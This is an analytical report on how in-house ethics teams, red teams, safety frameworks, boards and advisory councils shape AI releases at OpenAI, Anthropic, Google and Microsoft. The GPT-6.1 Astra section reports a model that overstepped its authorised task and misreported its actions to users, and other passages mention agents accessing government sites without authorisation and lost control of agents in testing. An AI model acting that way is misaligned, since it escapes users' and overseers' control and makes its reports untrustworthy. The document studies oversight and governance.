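Deng and colleagues reviewed the widest range of evidence on whether in-house teams have grown stronger. They searched academic databases for peer-reviewed studies published from 2018 to August 2025, followed the citations, and grouped the findings of the 161 papers by theme.

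Researchers found a clear change around 2023. In earlier studies, individual enthusiasts tested for bias when they had time, often after a public complaint. Later studies describe specialist jobs, standard testing procedures and routine documentation, which some companies now count towards employees' performance targets. Most of this evidence compares different people at different times, and later researchers could recruit from jobs that barely existed before, so the trend may look stronger than it is. One researcher, Vaast, avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They reported that people around them now took AI ethics more seriously.

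Companies' priorities have changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 papers, including recent ones, mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking. Tests could also be misleading when practitioners were poorly trained. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model.

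The review also lists customer demand among the arguments that work. In two studies, efforts to make models explainable won support inside the company once customers asked for explainability. This is consistent with the power large customers have over developers, and it gives internal advocates a reason to talk to the sales team.

Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, though their findings are unflattering to the industry. A bigger limitation is that most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and the stakes may lead people to behave differently. Until that research is done, applying these findings to the leading developers involves some guesswork.

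### Red teams that test too late

Red teamers attack their own side's system to find its faults before anyone else does. For generative AI, this often means trying to make a model produce harmful content. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did this or similar work. Five were university researchers, and most of the others worked for technology companies. More than half had less than a year's experience.

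Eleven participants described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing that began just before release. By then, serious flaws are hard to fix. One outside team testing weather prediction software shut off the sensors that fed the AI system. The team had also generated fake disaster reports, which managers at first liked as possible material for social media. When the managers understood how deep the flaw went, they angrily ordered the attacks to stop. The tester said the managers wanted the "blue team", the defenders, to win, although the defenders had no way to fix the problem.

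Red teams were usually smaller and more junior than the people they tested. On one project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. On another, the red team consisted of four part-time interns.

An outside standard can make up for some of this weakness. A company that made an app for trying on clothes and make-up could not at first meet Apple's requirements for release on the App Store, which gave it a reason to fix the faults regardless of what it thought of its testers. But companies may do only what the standard requires. A tester at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would focus on the worst offender and stricter safety would annoy customers.

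Regulation also determines what counts as a harm. Two participants spent their time checking whether a model would repeat words from a list of sensitive terms. Government agencies helped compile one of these lists, which had four or five thousand entries. This work may reduce the company's legal risk without protecting any user, so a red teamer is not necessarily an ethics advocate.

Ren and colleagues' sample is small, and only nine of the papers in Deng's review included anyone from Asia, so it is hard to tell how typical these Chinese workplaces are. Still, the American interviewees describe the same late testing and resentment of anyone who might delay a launch.

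### What interviews can show about causes

Interviews are good evidence of how persuasion works. When people at different companies independently describe product teams asking for an ethics review at the last minute, the cause probably goes beyond one bad manager. A single credible account can also disprove a general claim, such as that a company with a formal review process will act on what reviewers find.

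But they are weak evidence that an advocate changed a product. Ahlawat's participants often admitted that they had little insight into how product teams reached their final decisions. They described their own side of the negotiation, but other people decided the result in a separate meeting.

Ethics workers are most persuasive when they appeal to the company's own interests, but this also makes it harder to tell whether they changed the decision. The better an argument fits those interests, the more likely it is that the company would have acted anyway. For example, if an ethics worker persuades a manager to fix a model by warning of a lawsuit, the company's lawyers might have demanded the same fix a month later. The ethics worker may still deserve credit for spotting the fault first or for getting it fixed before launch.

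The samples also have gaps that nobody can measure. Ali and colleagues interviewed fewer than one in six of the people they contacted. Those who refused because of confidentiality agreements may have seen the worst disputes, or they may have won arguments that their company does not want to discuss.

Only two of the 161 papers in Deng's review reported a controlled experiment. Ahlawat and colleagues call for research on causes and usefully suggest measuring how often product changes are approved despite exceeding a bias threshold. A company could learn more by introducing a compulsory review in some product teams before others and comparing what they release. It would have to run the comparison itself or give outsiders access to its records, because nobody else has them.

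### Teams cut, dissolved or overruled

A few disputes have become public because a company removed a team or overruled it. The main cases since 2020 are these:

| Date | Team | What happened | Company's explanation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to February 2021 | Google, Ethical AI | Both leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, left | Gebru resigned (she says Google fired her); Mitchell broke security rules | Marian Croak took charge of a wider responsible AI group |
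| March 2023 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Microsoft laid off the remaining members | It had added responsible AI staff elsewhere | The Office of Responsible AI continued to set policy |
| March 2023 | Google, reviewers of the Bard chatbot | Two reviewers opposed the launch and lost | Senior leaders judged a limited experiment acceptable | Google launched Bard with disclaimers |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | OpenAI dissolved the team after its leaders resigned | It wanted to spread the work across its research | John Schulman led alignment work until he left in August |
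| October 2025 | Meta, risk review | Meta cut staff who checked products for privacy and other risks | The programme had matured | Automated checks took over routine decisions |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | OpenAI dissolved the team | Routine reorganisation | Members moved to other teams; their leader became "chief futurist" |

The table omits individual dismissals, such as that of OpenAI's Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026.

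The launch of Google's chatbot Bard is the most direct test of internal reviewers' influence over a release. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two Google reviewers had tried to block Bard because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper's sources, their director, Jen Gennai, altered their assessment to play down the risks. Gennai said that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, and that it was not the reviewers' job to decide whether an experiment should go ahead. Google launched Bard despite the reviewers' objections. They may have helped to secure Bard's disclaimers, but Google had its own reasons to warn users about a chatbot that gave false answers.

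At Microsoft, the team had already shrunk from about 30 people to seven in an October 2022 reorganisation, according to the newsletter Platformer. An executive told its members at the time that company leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. The team had warned that an image generator could hurt artists' livelihoods. Platformer reported that Microsoft began testing the tool with the public without adopting the team's proposals, while Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the concerns.

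We can learn less about releases from the other cases. Gebru's dispute with Google concerned a research paper on the risks of large language models. Superalignment did long-term research, and never got the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised. Closing a team doesn't prove that the company wanted to silence it. Microsoft was laying off 10,000 people when it closed its team. Reporters are also more likely to notice a famous team closing than a company quietly hiring ten people to do similar work.

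Companies usually say that the work will continue elsewhere, often closer to the product. This has some merit, since Ahlawat's participants struggled to learn what product teams were planning, and a colleague inside the team would know. But that colleague may report to a manager whose launch they would delay by objecting, and may have nobody to turn to if the manager rejects the objection.

Meta's cuts could affect ethics workers well outside the teams that lost staff. In-house advocates attach their checks to privacy and risk reviews because a person has to read the answers and can ask awkward questions. If software approves most products, advocates have to influence the software's rules and will have fewer chances to raise harms those rules do not cover.

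## Safety thresholds and committees that can block a release

Several developers have written rules that bar them from releasing a model until it passes certain tests or has certain safeguards. If a manager rejects an ethics worker's objection, the worker can then point to a rule that executives have already accepted and take the matter to a group outside the product team. The value of such a safety framework depends on who applies it, who can override the result and who can rewrite the rules.

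### From a threshold to a decision

The process starts with a written threshold. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "high" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

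The people who write the thresholds also decide which dangers to leave out. OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category in April 2025 and said it would handle the problem through other policies. After that, an employee worried about a manipulative model could no longer cite a threshold. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

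Staff then test the model. A superficial test can make a dangerous model look safe, so companies often commit to drawing out the model's full capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this commitment among the features that published frameworks share, along with a timetable for testing and conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's staff report their findings on the model's capabilities and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel of company leaders. The testers cannot decide anything, but they have influence because they choose how to describe the results and how much doubt to express, and the people above them are unlikely to rerun the tests.

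After executives accept or reject the group's recommendation, the board committee can review their decision. If the committee does nothing, the decision stands.

Applying a safety threshold requires judgement at almost every step. OpenAI has no number for "sufficiently" reduced risk, and two honest people could interpret the same test results differently. A threshold therefore rarely blocks a release by itself, but it does require executives to decide, on the record, that the safeguards are good enough.

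### The rules at three developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide these powers differently. They often revise their rules, so the first row of the table shows which version each column covers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025, with changes made in 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 |
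| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; since 2026 also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in special cases | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council |
| Who can overrule | The board, through its Safety and Security Committee | The board | No separate body named |
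| Who can change the rules | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | The board, after consulting the Trust | The company |
| What the company publishes | System cards for major models | System cards and, since 2026, periodic risk reports | Model cards |

In each company, people who work there make the first decision. Anthropic's 2025 rules required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the Trust before going ahead. The directors could then object, but the executives did not need their consent.

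AI companies can loosen the safety rules they set for themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

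OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework partly to cover practices that go beyond the legal duties in its Frontier Governance Framework. The head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel are among those who can propose changes to the governance framework, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. At least one senior safety official can therefore formally propose tighter rules as well as apply the existing ones.

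### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

On paper, this committee has the strongest power over releases at any of the three companies. In October 2025 OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Before the move, OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Delaware's statement of no objection and OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with California set out what the committee can do.

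The committee belongs to the Foundation's board. It oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models, and can order additional safeguards or halt a release even if the model has passed every threshold in the company's framework. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the corporation's, although he can observe the corporation's meetings. On safety questions, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

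A promise made to two attorneys general is harder to abandon quietly than a company policy. But the two boards shared nearly all their directors when the new structure began, so the people who would review a launch had also overseen the business that planned it. The committee can demand reports, but it still depends on the company for information because it has to know what to ask for.

Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays until the company met certain conditions. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Executives may also fix problems in advance because they expect the committee to ask about them, and even the committee's minutes would not show that influence.

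### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Trust has power over directors rather than releases. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its public offering, the Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The stock pays nothing and generally carries no vote on other shareholder business. The Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who choose new trustees after consulting the company.

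The Trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and its stock does not let it directly stop a launch. If the trustees objected to a model due in three weeks, they would have to persuade the directors to overrule the executives, or replace those directors with ones who would. The Trust's approval rights in special cases come from the scaling policy, which the board can amend.

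Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust's original design also entitled it to advance notice of certain important board actions. Executives normally decide on releases, so that right might not give the trustees any warning of a launch. A dispute about a model would more naturally reach the board's safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust appointed Narasimhan, and Anthropic stressed his experience of getting more than 35 new medicines through development and approval.

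Critics have long questioned whether the Trust could withstand shareholder opposition. Before the public offering, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The prospectus addresses part of this concern, since public investors cannot outvote the founders' special share on general matters. Financial Express reports that each of the seven founders gets one vote on how to use that share.

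thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the arrangement protects a cautious decision far better from impatient investors than from the founders, who include the chief executive. He also sees the Trust as a good general governance body without a particular focus on AI safety. An advocate who wants to delay a model at Anthropic should probably start with the founders.

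### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent example of a company stopping its own release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected to build the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and had designed it to do more complex work with less human help.

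OpenAI confirmed on Monday 28 September that it was holding the model back, after The Wall Street Journal broke the story. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on reporting its work to users. In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions, and OpenAI found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. Rai reported that it also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

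CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement in which Jain described a trade-off. OpenAI wants a model to keep working when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models. But a persistent model may get past the obstacle in a way that nobody authorised. Suppose a user asks a model to update a database and the password fails. A lazy model gives up, while an overeager one might look for somebody else's password. If it then reports only that it has updated the database, the user has no reason to check how it did so.

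OpenAI judged these failures against a standard of behaviour. They do not correspond to the capability thresholds in the 2025 Preparedness Framework, which cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Jain called the standard an "extremely high bar" but gave no figure, so outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or whether OpenAI's earlier models would have passed.

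Press reports described OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as a delay, a shelving or a cancellation. In November OpenAI called it a postponement that gave the company more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November for professional use and for building into other products, 50 days after it announced that it was holding back 6.1. Exame's account of the November launches does not include GPT-6.1 Astra.

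If GPT-6.2 Astra was effectively the replacement, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for an improvement on GPT-6 Astra, depending on the intended date in October. If OpenAI had always planned 6.2 for November, customers missed one intermediate version.

### Whether OpenAI's staff stopped it

The objection apparently came before the decision, since the Associated Press (2026) attributed the delay to security concerns that OpenAI's researchers had voiced. The decision also changed, since OpenAI had planned an October launch. Jain cited test standards, which is stronger evidence than a general statement about responsibility because it identifies what the model did wrong. But neither CBS News nor the Associated Press described an executive who wanted to launch anyway, so the researchers may have won an argument or may have delivered results that everyone accepted.

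OpenAI had other reasons for caution. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. Altman had also endorsed a call for the industry to slow down, so releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been especially embarrassing that month. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra 25 days earlier, so it still had a new flagship to sell while it worked on the successor.

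Political pressure was less consistent. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was due at the White House the next day, but President Trump had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails. In California, by contrast, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The subpoena came two days after the decision and so could not have caused it, although OpenAI's lawyers may have expected a subpoena.

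The test results, rather than any of this pressure, best explain why OpenAI stopped this model in particular. OpenAI had released two others, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the previous week, and a spokesperson said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A company mainly trying to look cautious would probably have slowed those launches too.

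Without the recent incidents, OpenAI might have launched the same model despite the results, with a warning and a promise to improve it. The safety staff very probably influenced the outcome by setting the standard and measuring the failure, but the timing made it much easier for executives to agree with them. Executives might also have made the same decision for commercial reasons, since businesses do not want software that misreports its own work.

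### OpenAI's requirements of 18 November

Seven weeks later, OpenAI described its safety reviews before internal use and public release. OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release if the evidence is insufficient, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

During research, OpenAI runs the model without an internet connection because it does not yet trust training alone to make the model behave. A central system can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Before employees can use the model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions and whether staff can monitor its reasoning. One test replays records of employees' past work in Codex to see how the new model would behave.

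This review matters because the model used internally has access to the open internet, the company's source code and its Slack messages. Before a public launch, OpenAI runs more tests, including automated attacks on the safeguards, and reviews the alerts from internal use. It adds outside testing for the most capable models.

OpenAI also asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, presented as a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. It accepts that this will slow releases, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. But in September OpenAI had called fully rigorous safety cases a goal, and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as strict as those in aviation or nuclear power.

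Any OpenAI employee can now propose that the company publicly disclose an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree. Employees can therefore make senior colleagues consider disclosure without first persuading a manager, but they cannot force publication, and the decision stays inside the company. The advisory group's role in the stage reviews is optional, since the group "may" check decisions at each stage.

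OpenAI linked the stricter requirements to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during research, so no review just before a launch could have stopped it. California makes a similar point in its lawsuit of 16 November, which a court has yet to decide. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. OpenAI has responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

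The July incident and the investigation that followed are more likely causes of OpenAI's requirements than California's lawsuit. OpenAI published the requirements two days after the state sued, which was almost certainly too little time to build the systems they describe. Internal advocates may have shaped details such as the right to propose disclosures, though the public accounts do not credit anyone.

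### A test that skipped the safety board

Requiring formal approval does little if a company can release a model to users without seeking it. In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review major releases of OpenAI's models. Late that year, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine on users in India.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that the test had used an unreleased version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval. He said that the board learned of it from reports of Bing behaving strangely and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, but later acknowledged that part of the test had used an early version of the model without prior review by the safety board.

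The test was small, and there is no evidence that the board would have refused permission. But OpenAI's own directors did not know that Microsoft had skipped the review, and a committee cannot veto a launch it does not know about. The Wall Street Journal reported that one director heard about the skipped review from an employee in a hallway rather than through the official channel.

### A launch date that came before the results

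OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework, then about five months old, when it tested GPT-4o in 2024, but it left little time for the process. The Washington Post reported that July that safety staff had felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a May launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. The Post also reported that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

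A member of the preparedness team said that a single week had been enough to complete the tests, but acknowledged that the schedule had been tight. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. These accounts are compatible with its claim that outside testers spent months with earlier versions, because the time pressure affected the formal tests near the end.

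The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing people familiar with the project, that further analysis after GPT-4o's launch found the model had exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's published assessment that August rated the persuasion risk "medium". The rules at the time allowed the company to release models rated medium, so more time before the launch would probably not have stopped the release.

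The case is more useful as evidence of the pressure a launch date creates. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. A tester who found a serious problem in the last few days would have had to ask executives to give up that date. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its own developer conference, when a new model would have been most welcome. That decision is one of the better signs that its standards had come to matter more.

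### The board that could fire the chief executive

OpenAI's directors could remove the chief executive, a much stronger power than a veto over one model. On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of the non-profit's board removed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were within their rights, as investors had no vote on the decision and the board's duty was to the company's mission.

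Within days of the OpenAI board firing Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Five days after the firing, OpenAI announced an agreement to bring him back. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

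The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. But distrust and safety concerns are hard to separate completely, because a board that doubts what executives tell it about safety cannot judge a launch properly. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The skipped review in India was among the events that had worried the directors.

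The directors lost mainly because the people needed to run the company could leave together and had somewhere else to work. The directors also gave staff almost no evidence for their decision, so employees had to choose between a popular chief executive and an unexplained accusation. A detailed account might not have changed employees' minds, given the money at stake, but without one the directors had little chance.

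### What a veto needs in order to hold

A narrow power may be easier to use than a sweeping one. OpenAI lost some sales and a conference announcement when it stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but it nearly lost most of its workforce when its board removed Altman. OpenAI's current committee can halt a model without dismissing anyone, so employees would have much less reason to revolt. Anthropic's Trust would have to remove directors if it could not persuade them, which puts it closer to the position of OpenAI's board in 2023.

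The committee also needs to hear about a launch early enough to postpone it. A rule that a model stays locked until the committee approves it would have prevented the test in India, provided engineers could not bypass the lock. A right to review decisions executives have already made offers less protection, because the committee must act quickly and will be blamed for the disruption. OpenAI's new stage reviews improve on this because reviewers ask for evidence earlier.

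Outsiders need a way to check whether the company has applied its own rules. According to Xinhua, California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state has not yet proved this, and a company can have good reasons not to publish every minor incident. But if the numbers are right, the public record was a poor guide to how often the safeguards failed.

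The Greek outlet InfoCom reported in December that Altman and Brockman have proposed common capability thresholds, with developers having to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are difficult to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

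Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about that much revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter, so the fine alone would not deter a profitable launch. But the law still helps internal advocates, who can now tell executives that ignoring the framework may be illegal. In-house ethics teams have found that this argument often succeeds when a lawyer makes it.

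## Advisory councils and ethics boards without a veto

Some companies ask outsiders for ethical advice without giving them the power to block a release. These advisory councils and ethics boards usually consist of academics, clinicians, lawyers or campaigners who have jobs elsewhere and meet the company's staff a few times a year.

### How an advisory body works

The company normally chooses the council's members. It can leave out its harshest critics, but it cannot appoint only allies, because a council without respected experts would do little for the company's reputation. OpenAI picked every member of its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, and within about three months they all opposed one of its plans.

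OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) lists the council's members, who include researchers in psychology, child development and human-computer interaction, but does not mention whether the company pays them. A professor with a permanent post can easily give up a modest fee, but a consultant might hesitate to offend a client. Unpaid members are freer to object but probably have less time to study a product.

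Members also need to know what they are objecting to. If they have heard only that a feature is coming, they can offer general warnings, but they need test results to argue that a particular error rate is too high. OpenAI promised the council regular check-ins, recurring meetings and contact with the teams it would advise, but not access to any particular documents or test results.

Councils, like in-house teams, have more influence before the company has committed itself, because members who oppose something the chief executive has announced are asking him to publicly reverse himself. OpenAI consulted individual council members while it was preparing ChatGPT's parental controls, and they helped it decide which controls to build first. Their comments also changed the tone of the messages that parents receive when a teenager appears to be in distress. The members influenced the release, although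 OpenAI already wanted the feature.

A company that rejects a council's published advice has to explain why to customers and reporters. It can ignore private advice with almost no consequences unless somebody leaks it. OpenAI said it would share what came out of the council's work, but it kept control over what to share.

A council that fails to persuade the company can appeal to its directors, speak publicly if the council's confidentiality terms allow, or resign. An adviser gives up much less by resigning than an employee does, since the employee loses a salary and may need legal protection against retaliation. But members can resign only once, and the company then has no reason to show them anything.

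### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI's staff had argued about sexual content for years before the company had a council. Much of this history comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times republished as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. In early 2021, executives noticed that much of the traffic from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on OpenAI's technology, was sexual. The game sometimes introduced violent sexual themes that the player had not asked for. OpenAI removed the game from its platform, and late that year safety employees wrote a ban on erotica into some of the company's first content policies.

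In 2024 some OpenAI employees and executives suggested a range of pornographic products. Colleagues replied that the company was already struggling to protect its users' mental health, and the ideas went no further. Internal advocates seem to have prevailed in this case, although the company had not yet announced a product or set a launch date.

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced the Expert Council, which had held its first session the week before. Hours later, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that he had not warned employees and that the timing frustrated some of them. Altman wrote the next day that he had meant erotica as just one example of giving adults more freedom. OpenAI planned to launch the feature in December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

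OpenAI told council members it was going ahead despite their strong reservations. When they met the company's representatives in January 2026, they were unanimous in their opposition and, according to the Journal's sources, furious. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to get access. Some users had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and one member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

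That month OpenAI also fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had spoken out against adult mode. TechSpot, summarising the Journal's reporting, wrote that OpenAI dismissed her after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination, an allegation she called "absolutely false". According to Futurism's Landymore, OpenAI said that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised" and that she had made valuable contributions.

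The timing makes it reasonable to ask whether her opposition contributed to her dismissal, but neither side has published evidence that would settle the question. Whatever the reason, the dismissal could have discouraged other critics, because colleagues knew she had opposed the feature and probably did not know the details of the complaint.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again, this time without a new date. A spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted to focus on improvements that mattered to more users, including gains in intelligence and personality. He added that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. The Journal's sources said internal concerns and technical problems had contributed to the delay.

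On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper it would first do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments. People at the company had also discussed scrapping the feature, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

Adult mode still had no launch date in September, and ChatGPT still restricted erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Pressure over young users has grown since OpenAI shelved the feature in March. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves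 or others. These lawsuits came too late to explain the March decision, but they make the feature riskier to revive. However, OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds in August, and if the company can reliably steer teenagers there, it will have a better case for letting adults do more.

### Why OpenAI shelved adult mode

By January, OpenAI knew about the council's objections and had told its members that it would proceed with the feature. By March it had shelved the feature, as the members wanted. Their advice had not been enough on its own, so something else must have changed in between.

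The members may still have had an indirect effect. Employees who disliked the plan could cite a unanimous panel of experts, and after the Journal quoted the "sexy suicide coach" warning, reporters would have repeated it at any launch. That publicity could have contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve the plan later in March, but not to the postponement early that month, which came before the Journal's article. OpenAI also said it was waiting because it wanted to study emotional attachments, which closely matches the council's main warning.

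However, OpenAI's staff had identified the same danger. Internal documents seen by the Journal listed emotional overreliance, compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of offline relationships. Some employees also doubted that erotica had anything to do with OpenAI's mission. Staff had more chances than the council to act on their doubts, because they were building the feature and could report that it was not ready. But they were divided. Some thought a ban on erotica relied on the same logic as past bans on discussing LGBT subjects.

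The engineers also had trouble making the feature work, because they had trained ChatGPT's models to avoid sexual content and found it hard to make them produce it reliably. When they added sexual material to the training data, the models also generated scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). AI Dungeon had produced similar scenes five years earlier. This fault could explain a delay even without any ethical objection, since no large company would knowingly launch a product that wrote illegal material, but it explains less well why OpenAI stopped trying to fix it.

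Age prediction was another obstacle. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with software, which at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to the Journal. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate about 12 million of them would have had access to erotic chats. The Next Web, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that the system could misclassify about 10% of all users, so the two figures may measure different things or come from different tests.

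A company can let fewer minors through by treating anyone the software cannot confidently classify as a child, but this also shuts out more adults, some of whom were already complaining that ChatGPT had mistaken them for teenagers. Identity checks would be more reliable but would put off users who do not want to show identification before an erotic chat. OpenAI's spokeswoman said its age prediction performed about as well as the rest of the industry's and would never be foolproof. A company that accepts some error has to decide how much, and the council's objection would have made a high error rate harder to defend.

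Investors objected for commercial reasons. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". This criticism undercut the business case for the feature, because Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue. The Next Web wrote that the investors' objections might have been decisive, while heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* gave equal weight to resistance inside the company. Neither article dates the objections, so it is unclear whether they influenced the first postponement in March.

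The lawsuits over users' deaths gave investors a reason to worry. OpenAI faced at least eight, including one from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025. That week, it had listed the lawsuits among the top risks to its business in a document for investors. But the Raines sued in August 2025, before Altman announced adult mode, so the threat of litigation did not deter him at first. A scandal at a competitor may have made the danger more vivid. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* notes that users of xAI's Grok had flooded X with fake undressed images of real people, some of them minors, and that some places had banned Grok.

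OpenAI was also cutting back on consumer products and shifting its focus to tools for businesses. In the same week, it closed its video app, Sora, which used a lot of computing power for the revenue it earned. No council had campaigned against Sora, so OpenAI might have dropped adult mode too even if every adviser had approved it.

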